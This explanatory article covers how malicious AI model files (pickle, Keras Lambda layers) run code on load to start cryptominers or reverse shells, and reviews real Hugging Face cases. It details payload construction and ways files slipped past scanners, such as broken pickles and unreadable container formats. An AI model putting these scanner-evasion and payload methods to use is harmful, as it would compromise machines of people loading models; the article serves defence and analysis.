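# Cryptomining and remote command risks from running untrusted AI models on GPU servers

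## Model files, GPU servers and cryptocurrency mining

Most people who use an AI model download a trained one from a public hub and load it on their own machine or on a rented server with GPUs, the graphics processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI. In several common file formats, a model file can contain instructions that the computer carries out on loading, with the permissions of whoever loads it. Attackers have exploited this, along with weaknesses in the software around models, to run their own code on other people's machines, which security researchers call remote code execution. Some then use the hardware to mine cryptocurrency (cryptojacking), while others want command-line access to the machine.

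### What a model file holds

A neural network consists of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, and an architecture, the sequence of calculations that uses them. A usable model also needs settings such as layer sizes and vocabulary, and a chat model needs a chat template, which formats a conversation into the model's input. If the standard libraries don't support the architecture, the model's maker may include Python code with the weights.

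PyTorch is a widely used machine-learning library. Its *Serialization semantics* recommends that users save only the "state dict", a table that pairs each set of numbers with its name. For a small normalisation layer, the table has five entries: a weight, a bias, a running mean, a running variance and a count of the batches the layer has processed. The table doesn't describe how to calculate with these numbers, so the user's own program has to build the layer first and then copy the values in.

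Saving the whole model object is more convenient because one call can restore everything, but the file then has to describe how to rebuild Python objects. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) points out that weights-only files shift part of the risk to the architecture code, which the user must get separately and which carries the same risk if it comes from an unverified source.

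A PyTorch file (usually .pt or .pth) is a ZIP archive. A folder inside it holds the raw numbers, and a separate entry holds the saved object in pickle, Python's built-in format for serialisation, which means writing a program's objects to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects (deserialisation), and the instructions can call functions.

The loader is the library code that reads the file and rebuilds the model in memory. *DITTO* (2026), a paper on a scanner for pickle-based models, divides loading into three stages: the loader finds the pickle data inside the archive, an interpreter executes the instructions, and the resulting objects form the model. According to PyTorch's documentation, its loading function, *torch.load*, puts the model's numbers in the CPU's memory first and then moves them to the GPU. So any code in the pickle runs on the CPU before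 anyone uses the model, even if someone loads the file only to see what is in it.

### Whose permissions the code gets

The loader runs inside the user's own process, a running program tied to the user's account. The operating system grants access by account and does not distinguish instructions the user wrote from those that came with the model. Code in the model file can therefore access whatever the account can, which may include research data, cloud passwords, login keys, the network and the GPUs.

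An account that can run a model on a GPU can also run a miner there without administrator rights. Restricting the account, or running the process in a container or virtual machine, limits what the code can reach. PyTorch's *Security Policy* recommends such isolation for untrusted models because "Pytorch models are programs".

### Which formats can carry code

Digregorio and colleagues sort formats into code-based ones, which serialise program objects directly, and data-based ones, which only describe the model. Pickle is code-based, while the newer safetensors and GGUF formats are data-based. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public model hub, released safetensors in September 2022 to prioritise security. GGUF followed in August 2023 as a single-file format for running language models quickly on local machines. *PickleBall* (2025), a paper on safer loading of pickle models, gives both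 dates.

| Format | What the file holds | Executable content by design? |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch .pt/.pth, unrestricted loading | Pickle instructions and raw numbers, for the weights or the whole model | Yes |
| PyTorch .pt/.pth, restricted loading | The same | The file can contain it, but the loader refuses functions outside an approved list |
| Keras .keras | ZIP archive with a JSON description and weights | Yes, in "Lambda" layers; safe mode, on by default, is meant to block them |
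| Keras .h5 (older format) | Architecture, weights and training settings | Yes, in "Lambda" layers |
| safetensors | A description and raw numbers | No |
| GGUF | Weights, settings and usually a chat template | No instructions for the loader, though other software interprets the template |

The two PyTorch rows describe one kind of file under two settings. Until version 2.6, PyTorch's loader used plain pickle unless the programmer chose otherwise. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the forum post announcing the new restricted default, mikaylagawarecki called the old default "inherently unsafe" and expected the change to improve safety "incrementally". In January 2026, OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) recorded a flaw in the restricted loader itself that could let a crafted file corrupt memory and potentially run code.

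Keras, another machine-learning library, has a safe mode that has not always worked as designed. Keras's Lambda layers let a modeller include arbitrary Python code in a network, which is a legitimate feature but an obvious hazard, and safe mode is meant to block them. Digregorio and colleagues found that a model's JSON description could also name ordinary Python functions as if they were layers, and Keras would import and run them even with safe mode on. Version 3.9 limited imports to a short list of trusted modules. The researchers also found that Keras silently ignored the safe-mode setting for .h5 files, which version 3.11.3 fixed.

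How the loader treats a model's description matters as much as the file format, so a plain-data format such as JSON is not enough protection on its own. *PickleBall* makes the related point that a format's security depends on the range of operations it allows, and safetensors allows very few because it encodes only weight values. TensorFlow's SavedModel format contains no pickle but allows many more operations, and the computation graph it stores can run arbitrary code by design, as Digregorio and colleagues note.

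### What the processor does and what the GPU does

A GPU server is an ordinary computer with GPUs added. NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, the chipmaker's guide to programming its GPUs, calls the main processor and its memory the host, and the GPU and its memory the device. Applications always start on the host. Host code copies data into the GPU's memory, tells the GPU to start a function, and then waits for the result or does other work. NVIDIA calls this function a kernel, a term unrelated to the kernel of an operating system.

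An example in NVIDIA's *Intro to CUDA C++* adds two lists of 1,024 numbers. The host program reserves memory, fills the lists and launches a kernel as four blocks of 256 threads, and each thread adds one pair. Running a language model works the same way on a much larger scale. The host program chooses the kernels, and the weights are numbers that the kernels process.

Weights by themselves cannot start a miner. A miner is an ordinary host process with a process number and a user account, and it reserves its own GPU memory and launches its own kernels. It needs nothing from the model, which can keep answering questions on the same GPU, perhaps more slowly. An administrator can therefore look for a miner in the host's process list and in the GPU's measurements of its own activity.

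### Proof of work, pools and wallets

Some cryptocurrencies use mining to decide who may add the next block of transactions to their shared ledger. A miner runs the block's data through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number, and changes a small part of the data until the output meets a condition. Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019) describes the classic condition, which requires the output to begin with a set number of zero bits. No shortcut is known, so miners have to keep trying different inputs.

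Each required zero bit halves the chance that an attempt succeeds, so with *k* required bits a miner needs 2^*k* attempts on average. At one million attempts per second, 20 bits take about one second and 40 bits take nearly thirteen days. Anyone can check the winning answer with a single hash, so it serves as proof of work. The network pays the winner in new coins, and over time each miner wins in proportion to its share of the total hash rate.

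A small miner working alone might wait years to find a block, so many miners join pools. The pool's server gives members work with an easier condition, counts results that meet it as evidence of effort, and divides the reward whenever a member finds a real block. Payment goes to a wallet, which is in effect a pair of cryptographic keys. The public key provides an address for receiving coins, and the secret key is needed to spend them. An attacker who installs a miner on a hijacked server only needs to configure it with a pool and an address. The secret key is never on the server, so seizing the server does not recover the coins.

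### Monero and the processor

Bitcoin miners use specialised chips that can only compute one hash function, and general-purpose computers cannot compete with them. Monero, a cryptocurrency built for private payments, uses a mining algorithm called RandomX that is designed to favour ordinary CPUs. Teuwen, Heitman and Grémy (2019), who reviewed RandomX for the security company Quarkslab, explain that it executes randomly generated code and uses a lot of memory, which CPUs handle well and specialised chips do not. The designers of RandomX also chose not to favour GPUs, reasoning that CPUs are more widespread and let more people take part.

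Monero also suits attackers because almost any compromised computer can mine it at a tolerable rate, and the open-source program XMRig, which attackers often install, makes mining easy to set up. On a GPU server, a Monero miner may run entirely on the host's many CPU cores, in which case GPU measurements would show nothing unusual. An attacker who wants to use the GPUs has to mine another coin.

### What Ethereum's change did to GPU mining

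For years that other coin was Ethereum. On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched from proof of work to proof of stake, in which participants qualify to add blocks by depositing coins. f2pool (2022), a mining pool, mined the last block under the old system. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* put the network's hash rate just before the switch at about 900 trillion hashes per second, equivalent to 9.5 million RTX 3080 cards, and suggested that the actual number of GPUs was nearer 20 million because many were older and slower.

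The remaining GPU coins could not absorb that capacity. The hash rate of Ethereum Classic, an older offshoot that still used mining, doubled to 158 trillion hashes per second, so it took in something under a tenth of what Ethereum had released. The influx reduced each miner's share of the rewards. In The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge*, Ethan Vera of the mining company Luxor said that even new hardware with electricity below three cents no longer made a profit there, and that 20% to 30% of miners had shut down. f2pool expected other coins to take over only 20% of the GPU hash rate in the longer run. That forecast was fairly accurate. DSHR's Blog's *The Power of Ethereum's Merge* (2022) reported that about 23% of former Ethereum miners were still mining a month later, and the share was falling.

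Few of the GPUs left idle when Ethereum ended mining went to Monero. Monero's hash rate rose from about 2.8 to 3.3 billion hashes per second around the time of the change, then fell back to 2.4 billion. DSHR's Blog compares these figures with Ethereum's and infers that a minute fraction of the idle GPUs could have overwhelmed Monero. That inference looks wrong, because one hash in RandomX, Monero's mining algorithm, takes far more work than one Ethereum hash, and GPUs are poor at it. The blog's guess that Monero's hash rate swings because malware does a good part of the mining is more plausible.

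Legitimate GPU miners lost their main source of income in 2022. Cryptojackers don't pay for the GPUs or the electricity, so they can still make money from coins that a legitimate miner would lose money on.

### Reverse shells and command channels

A shell is a program that reads typed commands and runs them. In an ordinary remote login, the administrator's computer opens a connection to the server. Firewalls commonly block strangers' incoming connections but allow outgoing ones, because servers have to fetch updates, packages and models.

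In a reverse shell, code on the victim's machine opens a connection to the attacker, who then types commands into it. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections lets this outgoing one through, and data can then flow in both directions. PyTorch's developers guard against this on their build servers, some of which run jobs from unrelated contributors one after another. An attacker with a reverse shell on such a server could wait for an official release build to run there, so the project builds its releases on fresh machines that it gives back afterwards.

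A "command channel" is, more broadly, any connection through which an outsider sends instructions to a compromised machine. Nobody has to type the instructions live, so a program that fetches a web page every hour and acts on what it finds there also has a command channel. Miners also connect outward, to their pool or to a relay in front of it. Outbound filtering, which blocks all outgoing connections except those to approved addresses, can therefore stop both miners and reverse shells.

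### How harmful code arrives

The most direct way to attack a GPU server is through the model file. In announcing PyTorch's safer default, mikaylagawarecki cited an intern at ByteDance who attacked training on a large cluster, partly by planting exploits in model checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Colleagues share checkpoints, so the danger isn't limited to files uploaded by strangers.

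Even if the weights are in safetensors, the code and text beside them can pose the same risk. Hugging Face's Transformers library, widely used to load models, has a setting that is supposed to keep a repository's own Python code from running without consent. Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, reported a flaw that let one field in a model's settings file bypass this protection. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described a related fault in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, which saved a repository's Python files to disk before asking for permission. Saving a file is less serious than running it, but the library should have asked first. Chat templates also carry risk, because a program has to interpret them. The security policy of llama.cpp, a program that runs GGUF models, advises users always to run untrusted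 models in a sandbox.

A library can contain malicious code even when the model is clean. A machine-learning program typically depends on dozens of packages, and each can run code when a user installs or imports it, with the same permissions as a model loader.

An attacker may also be able to run a miner on a server whose operator has downloaded nothing. According to PyTorch's security policy, its tools for spreading work over several machines accept connections from anywhere and run the work they receive without checks, so they are for private networks only. If an operator exposes such a service to the internet, a stranger can submit a miner as a job.

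Cryptocurrency mining can also start through a model's use of tools. A program connected to a language model may treat some of the model's text output as a command and run it on the host. If that command starts a miner, the miner runs as a host process with the permissions of the program's account. This can happen even if no outsider has put malicious code in any file.

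## The 2025 demonstration of a model that starts a miner when loaded

*Crypto Miner Attack* (Szabo and Hadad, 2025), published in February 2025, includes code for two model files that start a cryptocurrency miner on the machine that loads them. The first is a pickle file built around Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. The second is a small Keras network with a Lambda layer. The models are included only to give someone a reason to load the files. Both files run the same command, which downloads the miner XMRig onto a Linux machine, unpacks it and starts it in the background.

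### How pickle rebuilds an object

A pickle file is a program for a simple interpreter, usually called the pickle machine. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* describes it as having no conditionals, loops or arithmetic. It reads instructions in order until it reaches STOP. Its working memory is a stack, a pile of values that instructions add to or take from at the top. It also has a numbered store, the memo, for objects that the program will use again.

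Most instructions only put a value on the stack or group values already there. Trail of Bits traced the fifteen instructions that rebuild a short list containing a number, some text and a small table, and none of them calls a function.

Two kinds of instruction reach outside the pickle machine:

- GLOBAL takes the name of a module (a file of Python code) and the name of something in it. It imports the module if necessary, finds the function or class, and puts it on the stack.
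- REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back.

Version 4 of the pickle format replaces GLOBAL with STACK_GLOBAL, which takes the two names from the stack, according to the Python Enhancement Proposals, the design documents for changes to Python. Szabo and Hadad's file uses version 4.

These instructions also have a legitimate use. *Dangerous Pickles* (Sangaline, 2017) disassembles the pickle of a small object that held only a name. Without its redundant steps, the pickle had ten instructions. Seven only moved data around. Of the other three, one looked up a function, one called it, and one restored the object's contents. A function call in a pickle is therefore normal, and the pickle machine treats a function that builds an object the same way as one that runs a shell command.

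Python's official *pickle* documentation explains that a pickle file stores a function's name but not its code, so the machine that loads the file must already have the function. Sangaline's first attempt used a class he had written to print a message when Python restored it, but loading failed in any program that lacked the class. An attacker can avoid this problem by naming a function that every Python installation has, such as *exec* or *eval*. Both run any Python code they receive as text, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* points out that the pickle can carry this text as an ordinary string.

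### How `__reduce__` puts a call in the file

Pickle generates these instructions when it saves an object. A Python class can include a method called `__reduce__`, which defines how pickle rebuilds objects of that class. When pickle saves an object, it calls this method, which normally returns a function and its arguments, sometimes with further items such as the object's contents. Pickle then writes these to the file as instructions for rebuilding the object. Python doesn't check whether the function has anything to do with the object.

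A harmless version looks like this:

```python
class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return print, ("hello",)
```

Saving a Greeting object writes a file that contains the name of the *print* function, the word "hello" and an instruction to call the function with that word. Nothing is printed until someone loads the file, and then "hello" appears on their screen. The file doesn't contain the Greeting class, and the person loading the file doesn't need it.

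Szabo and Hadad's class is built the same way, but instead of *print* it uses a function that passes text to the operating system's shell. Python runs the class's `__reduce__` method on the attacker's machine while saving the file. Szabo and Hadad mistakenly write that loading the file triggers the method, but loading only makes the function call that the method specified. The evidence in a suspect file is therefore the function's name and its argument, because the file contains neither the attacker's class nor its `__reduce__` method.

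### A call to *print*, instruction by instruction

Suppose someone puts the greeting before a saved piece of text, "model data", which stands in for a real model. The file looks like this when written with the older, more readable instructions:

| Instruction | What the pickle machine does | Stack afterwards, bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL builtins print | Finds the *print* function | *print* |
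| MARK | Puts down a marker | *print*, marker |
| UNICODE "hello" | Adds the text | *print*, marker, "hello" |
| TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into a list of arguments and removes the marker | *print*, ("hello") |
| REDUCE | Takes both items off, calls *print* with "hello", and adds the result | None |
| UNICODE "model data" | Adds the text | None, "model data" |
| STOP | Returns the top item | |

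The fifth step prints "Hello" on the screen. *Print* returns None, Python's empty value, which stays at the bottom of the stack, where no later instruction uses it. STOP returns only the top item, which is the data the user wanted, and the program continues as if the file contained nothing else.

Hugging Face tried almost the same thing with a real file that held a saved sentence, inserting instructions ahead of the sentence to print a message. Loading the file printed the message and then returned the sentence intact. The listing of the file's bytes shows the original pickle, including its own header, unchanged after the inserted instructions.

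Szabo and Hadad build their file in a single pass with a modified pickle writer, which saves the object containing the command, then the Llama model, then one STOP opcode. When a victim loads the file, the command leaves a status number on the stack, the model is placed on top of it, and the loader returns the model. The command runs in the background, so loading doesn't wait for the download to finish.

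File size doesn't reveal the added code either. At two bytes per weight, 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes, while the added instructions take up a few hundred bytes. Even a payload that carries replacement weights can be small compared with the model. In *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*, a 2024 follow-up, Trail of Bits injected code that made GPT-2-XL, an older language model, give dangerous medical advice. The company found that such a change can add less than 0.1% to the file size.

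The victim in the paper has to open the file with Python's *pickle.load*. Szabo and Hadad describe this function as similar to PyTorch's *torch.load*, but *torch.load* has used restricted loading by default since PyTorch 2.6. Their file would still work against a program that uses plain pickle or turns off PyTorch's restricted loading.

### Warnings since 2003

Python's maintainers had described the underlying problem 22 years earlier. Older versions of Python had a safety check that refused to call functions during loading unless someone had marked them as safe. Van Rossum and Peters (2003) removed the check in *PEP 307*, writing that nobody had done the audit needed to show that it worked and that bugs in Python 2.2 made it easy to bypass. They thought users were better off knowing that a format was insecure than trusting an untested protection, so Python 2.3 replaced the check with a warning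 not to load pickles from untrusted sources. Szabo and Hadad date public knowledge of deserialisation attacks to a 2006 conference talk about Java, but *PEP 307* had described the risk in Python three years earlier.

In 2017, after reading that warning many times, Sangaline decided to find out what a malicious pickle would look like. He wrote one with six instructions that printed a message. It had nothing to do with AI models, but he noted that the same method could run system commands.

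Trail of Bits connected the problem to machine learning in 2021, when it released Fickling, a tool for inspecting and modifying pickle files. It also demonstrated a PyTorch model that, when loaded, listed the files in the current directory and sent them to a remote server. The company was particularly concerned about cloud services that run models supplied by their customers. It had reported its concerns on 25 January to the maintainers of PyTorch and of PyTorch Hub, a directory of shared models, who replied within two days that they would consider adding more warnings. The maintainers vetted submissions to the directory for quality and usefulness but did not carefully audit the code, and they believed users were responsible for determining whether a model was trustworthy. Trail of Bits thought this was insufficient, and the later change to PyTorch's default suggests that its developers eventually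 agreed, at least in part.

The pickle half of Szabo and Hadad's 2025 paper used a known kind of attack. A payload that can send files to a stranger's server can also download a miner, and they wrote out the mining version.

### Python code inside a Keras layer

Their second file works differently. Each layer of a neural network takes in numbers and passes on other numbers, and a Keras Lambda layer does so with any short Python function that the modeller writes. A harmless layer with a side effect could use this function:

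```python
lambda x: print("hello") or x
```

In Python, "A or B" gives B whenever A counts as false. The *print* function returns None, which counts as false, so the layer prints its greeting, then passes on its input *x* unchanged. Szabo and Hadad use the same construction with their download command. A successful command returns zero, which also counts as false, so the layer doesn't change the network's calculations.

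Pickle could only have stored the name of such a function, but Keras stores its bytecode, the low-level instructions that Python translates a program into before running it. Because this bytecode is encoded in the model's description, an attacker can put new code directly in the file, without having to find a suitable function on the victim's machine.

Bytecode is tied to its environment, so a malicious Lambda layer made with one version of Python may fail on another. According to a warning in the Keras source code, the format is "fundamentally non-portable" and such layers should be loaded only in the environment that saved them. Szabo and Hadad don't mention this limitation, which makes their second route less dependable than their first.

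When the file is loaded, Keras first turns the stored bytecode back into a function without running it. Keras then reconnects the layers by calling them on a stand-in input, which runs the Lambda function before the user has asked the model for a prediction. OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, confirms that loading a file of the type used in the paper is enough to run the code. Szabo and Hadad add that the code runs again when the model makes predictions, but they don't say whether that would start a second miner.

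### How far Keras has closed the second route

Keras 2.13 introduced safe mode, which refuses to load Lambda layers that contain bytecode. The CERT Coordination Center's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) gave the original problem the number CVE-2024-3660, a standard label for a publicly known flaw. Google, which develops TensorFlow, didn't consider it a flaw because TensorFlow's documentation already warned that running an untrusted model amounts to running untrusted code. The centre published anyway to give users a reason to upgrade. It doubted that everyone downloading models from public hubs had understood the warning, and suspected that many expected a model only to compute predictions.

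When the paper came out, upgrading Keras would not have stopped its file. Szabo and Hadad, who never mention safe mode, saved their model in the older .h5 format, and Keras ignored safe mode for .h5 files until version 3.11.3. The centre's note had pointed out this gap. The person who later reported it to Keras asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what they would expect to happen to an .h5 file in safe mode, and none guessed correctly. The fix to Keras 3 does not help anyone still using Keras 2, which has the same gap.

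A Lambda layer can be dangerous even with no bytecode in it. JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025) appeared a month after the miner paper and describes CVE-2025-1550, a flaw that Peng Zhou had found independently. Safe mode still let a layer's description name an ordinary Python function, but Keras would call that function only with a block of numbers as the first argument and named options as the rest. JFrog's researchers found a sorting function in Python's standard library that fits those restrictions and accepts a second function as an option, and they used it to run a shell command with safe mode on.

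JFrog called the fix in Keras 3.9 partial. A model's description could still name functions in Keras's own packages. One of these functions downloads files and can save them wherever the description specifies, so an attacker could use it to add a login key to the victim's account. OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* records a bypass of this kind, in which an attacker uses built-in Keras functions to overwrite files they choose.

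More flaws followed:

- HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) includes a test model that loads from Hugging Face with safe mode explicitly on. The company, which specialises in AI security, reported the flaw on 30 July 2025. Keras published a fix two weeks later, and the public learned of the problem on 17 October.
- OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) describes a layer type in Keras 3.13.0 that could load an outside TensorFlow model despite safe mode. The attacker's code ran once the user asked for a prediction.
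- Red Hat's *Bug 2496942 (CVE-2026-12481)* (2026) concerns the check on Lambda bytecode itself, which treated "safe mode not set" as "safe mode off". According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026), this affected programs that rebuilt a single layer or copied a model without going through the normal loading function, and versions 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 fixed it.
- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12484* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that one layer type in Keras 3.15.0 called PyTorch's loader with its restriction turned off. This is the paper's first route reached through the second, because a Keras description could lead to an ordinary unrestricted pickle.

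Some of these flaws do not affect someone who loads a complete model in the usual way, and the last two mainly concern programs that handle layer descriptions directly. But safe mode has needed repairs every year since CERT published its note. An up-to-date Keras should stop the file that Szabo and Hadad made. It seems unwise to rely on it to stop future malicious files, and JFrog also recommends sandboxing and scanning rather than trusting individual patches.

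### Did the GPU mine anything?

The paper's code shows how to start a program on the host, although its title refers to an attack on GPUs. The paper doesn't establish whether that program then used the GPU, or to what effect.

The paper gives no figures for hash rate, earnings, power use, memory use or model slowdown, and it doesn't show the output of a successful run. Each code listing ends with a comment saying that the system has been exploited. The commands would very likely work, since they rely on well-documented behaviour of pickle and Keras, but the "significant financial and computational costs" in the abstract are an expectation rather than a measured result.

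The choice of miner adds to the doubt about whether the demonstration used the GPU. Szabo and Hadad describe XMRig as a miner for both CPUs and GPUs, but do not say which coin they mined or what settings they used. If it mined Monero, as XMRig usually does, it may not have used the GPU at all. The owner would still be paying for stolen computing, but on the CPU rather than the GPU, which is the paper's subject. Measuring GPU activity before and after loading the model would have shown whether the miner used the GPU.

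The paper's explanation of why such an attack would be hard to notice is even weaker. It states that malicious code can evade tools that watch the CPU by spreading across many GPU cores. This confuses the command in the model file with the mining work. The command runs on the host, where ordinary security software can observe it opening a network connection, writing files to disk and starting a new process. Only the hash calculations could spread across the GPU's cores, and they don't hide the process that launched them.

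Szabo and Hadad have a better point when they observe that heavy GPU use looks normal on a machine that runs AI models. But they didn't test any monitoring tool against their miner, so they can't say how much harder this makes detection. They also conclude that scanning files before loading is "far more effective" than monitoring for trouble afterwards. That may be right, but they didn't run a scanner on their two files either.

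They also do not discuss how the attack could fail. Trail of Bits noted in its 2024 article that pickle attacks are difficult to carry out in practice, because the payload runs in an environment the attacker has never seen. This attack needs a Linux machine with the right download tool, permission to write and run files, and internet access, first to fetch the miner and then to reach a mining pool. With outbound filtering in place, the model would load, but the download would fail in the background and no mining would take place.

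## Models on Hugging Face that gave attackers a command line, 2024 to 2026

Szabo and Hadad wrote their files to illustrate a point in a paper. By then, other people had uploaded payloads to Hugging Face, where anyone could download them. The payloads that worried security researchers most opened a reverse shell. The published analyses leave little doubt that these payloads worked, but contain much less evidence that they harmed anyone, and it is often unclear whether the uploader was a criminal or a researcher.

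### JFrog and the "baller" models

In early 2024, JFrog was scanning every new model on Hugging Face several times a day. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* counted about 100 malicious models, with PyTorch files the largest group. The article says this count covers only models with "real, harmful payloads". But it also attributes most "malicious" payloads to researchers and bug-bounty hunters, who earn rewards for finding flaws, and one of its examples only opens the calculator on a Mac. The second description seems more accurate. A news article about the findings, *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024), counted ten models as truly malicious.

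One of the ten was a PyTorch file from a new user called baller423. When the file was loaded, its code checked the operating system, connected to a fixed address and attached a shell to the connection. On Linux and macOS it did this in a separate thread, so loading could continue. On Windows it retried until it connected, then blocked the loader while the shell stayed open, so a Windows user would probably have noticed that the model never finished loading.

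The reverse shell gave the attacker full control of the machine only if the victim's account had administrator rights or the attacker found a way to get them, although JFrog writes that it gave full control.

The address belonged to a South Korean research network, which suggested to JFrog that researchers were behind the model. Soon after the model was removed, the same payload appeared with other addresses, in some cases under an account called star23. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (*Models Are Codes*, 2024) traced ten star23 models to servers in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland, and suspected that the attacker was using intermediaries to hide the real location. The models carried the label "for research use" and a warning not to download them. JFrog objected that researchers should not publish working exploits that connect to a real server. A written warning also doesn't stop a program that downloads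 models automatically.

At the time, Hugging Face's scanner marked suspicious pickle files as "unsafe" but didn't stop people from downloading them. The company blocked one star23 model after several users reported it. JFrog takes these reports as a sign that the users were victims, although they may only have inspected the file.

To learn what the attacker wanted, JFrog set up a decoy machine with fake passwords and the kind of software a data scientist would use. The machine stayed connected to the attacker's server for a day but received no commands before the connection dropped. No later investigation observed an attacker at work either. JFrog gives no download figures for the baller423 model and doesn't say how long it was online.

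### nullifAI and the file that breaks halfway

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two more models with reverse shells and named the technique nullifAI. One was called "ballr7", and Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* noted that its name resembled those JFrog had found. Again, the payload's method depended on the operating system, and it connected to a fixed address.

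Picklescan, the scanner that Hugging Face used, had not marked either model as unsafe. ReversingLabs thought this was probably because the uploader had packaged them in a different kind of archive from PyTorch's usual one. PyTorch's normal loading function can't open that kind of archive, so a victim would have had to unpack it by hand and load the pickle inside. The two files were therefore unlikely to compromise ordinary users.

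The pickle was also broken, which turned out to be the more important discovery. The pickle machine carries out each instruction as it reads it, without checking the file first, so a fault has no effect until the machine reaches it. In the earlier greeting example, "hello" would still appear on the screen if the file were damaged after the REDUCE step.

ReversingLabs tested this with two harmless pickles that each wrote a line of text to a new file. They were identical except that one contained a faulty instruction just before the end. Picklescan warned about the intact pickle, but on the broken one it stopped with an error and did not report the dangerous function. Loading the broken pickle also caused an error, but only after it had written the text file.

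A scanner and a loader are separate programs and can give different results for the same file. It is safest to treat a file as unchecked if the scanner can't read it to the end. A payload can run even if the load fails, so someone who assumes the download was corrupt and tries again may run it a second time.

ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken files. Help Net Security estimated from screenshots of the repositories that the models had been online for more than eight months. Neither source gives a download count. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of a new method than an attempt to catch victims, since the uploader hadn't imitated any popular model.

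### PyTorch files that fetched remote-access malware

Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch files that did more than open a shell. The security company found several of them under one suspicious Hugging Face account, including two that were only 495 bytes long. Loading either of those two ran a command that downloaded a script from the attacker's server and passed it to the shell without saving it to disk. The script then fetched and started a separate program.

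A third file checked the processor type, downloaded a 2.8 MB Linux program from the same Hugging Face repository, gave it permission to run and launched it. Rapid7 identified the program as built with VShell, a remote-control toolkit originally meant for security teams that simulate attacks. VShell lets its operator run commands, transfer files and start other programs in memory. This copy contacted its server through Cloudflare Tunnel, which hides a server's real address behind Cloudflare's network.

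A reverse shell like baller423's depends on the program that loaded the model, so closing that program would normally break the connection. A separately launched program can keep running afterwards, which gives the attacker more time.

Storing the malware on Hugging Face also weakens outbound filtering. A server that downloads models needs access to Hugging Face, so its filter would let the malware download through too. The filter should still block the malware from connecting to the attacker's server, unless the operator has approved Cloudflare's tunnel addresses.

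Hugging Face was already showing a warning about the files when Rapid7 examined them. Rapid7 does not report download counts or how long the files were online. It notes that suspected Chinese state hackers have used the VShell toolkit, but copies circulate freely, so its use is weak evidence about who uploaded the files.

### Two discoveries in spring 2026

On 30 March 2026, Hala Ali, a researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University, reported a fake copy of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) gives the file's size as 10.2 KB. The accompanying settings described a 24-layer network, which would need about 300 MB of weights, but the file held no real weights. The settings served only to get the Transformers library to load the pickle file, which then opened a reverse shell to a rented Amazon server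 in Singapore.

The model had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner result on its page read either "No issue" or "Queued", even though the shell command was in the file as plain text. The uploader had used an old PyTorch container format that the loader still accepted but the scanners could not read. Academic researchers had already described this gap, but Ali believed nobody had exploited it on a real platform before. Hugging Face removed the model after her report.

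As with nullifAI, the scanner and the loader treated the file differently, but this time the victim didn't have to unpack anything by hand. PyTorch's restricted loading should have refused the function call, so the file mainly threatened people who had an older version of PyTorch or had switched the restriction off. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* doesn't discuss restricted loading.

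The second discovery came on 5 May. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository that supposedly held LoRA weights, a small add-on that adjusts a larger model. Loading either of its two files ran commands that identified the user, the machine and its Linux version. The payload also read the system's list of accounts and collected environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access keys for other services. It then made encrypted connections to several outside servers.

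This payload could have given an attacker the keys to other systems, though it did not give anyone a live command line. The keys may be worth more. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but people could still download it when Ali reported it. Her report gives no download count or upload date.

Ali reported "possible data exfiltration", meaning that stolen data may have left the machine. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026), a later paper on the tool that found both models, states outright that the payload sent data out. The original caution seems justified, since the connections were encrypted and the published report doesn't show what went through them.

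### Researchers' tests and criminal use

Ali and Case call both spring models real-world malware. That fits what the code did, but the uploaders' intentions are less clear. Both repositories had "test" in their names. The fake Qwen2 model went through eleven uploads in two days, the last five within eleven minutes, which suggests that someone was adjusting it by trial and error. A criminal, a student or a bug-bounty hunter might work like that. Sending back a username and a machine name is also a simple way for a tester to prove that code ran, although collecting environment variables goes beyond what that proof requires.

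Collections of known malicious models also include many harmless tests. When Ali and Case ran the 84 malicious files gathered for the *PickleBall* study, 16 only printed text and four only wrote small harmless files. Some of these tests come from security companies. JFrog uploaded a model to show that Hugging Face's scanner would miss it, and Zhao and colleagues illustrate their analysis with a file from the same account.

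A repository that appeared in May 2026 was much more clearly malicious. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI model's page with instructions to run an added script. On Windows, the script eventually installed a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The attacker kept the command for the script on a public text-sharing site and could therefore change the payload without changing the repository. Victims had to run the script themselves, and the attack did not involve loading model weights.

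### Downloads are not infections

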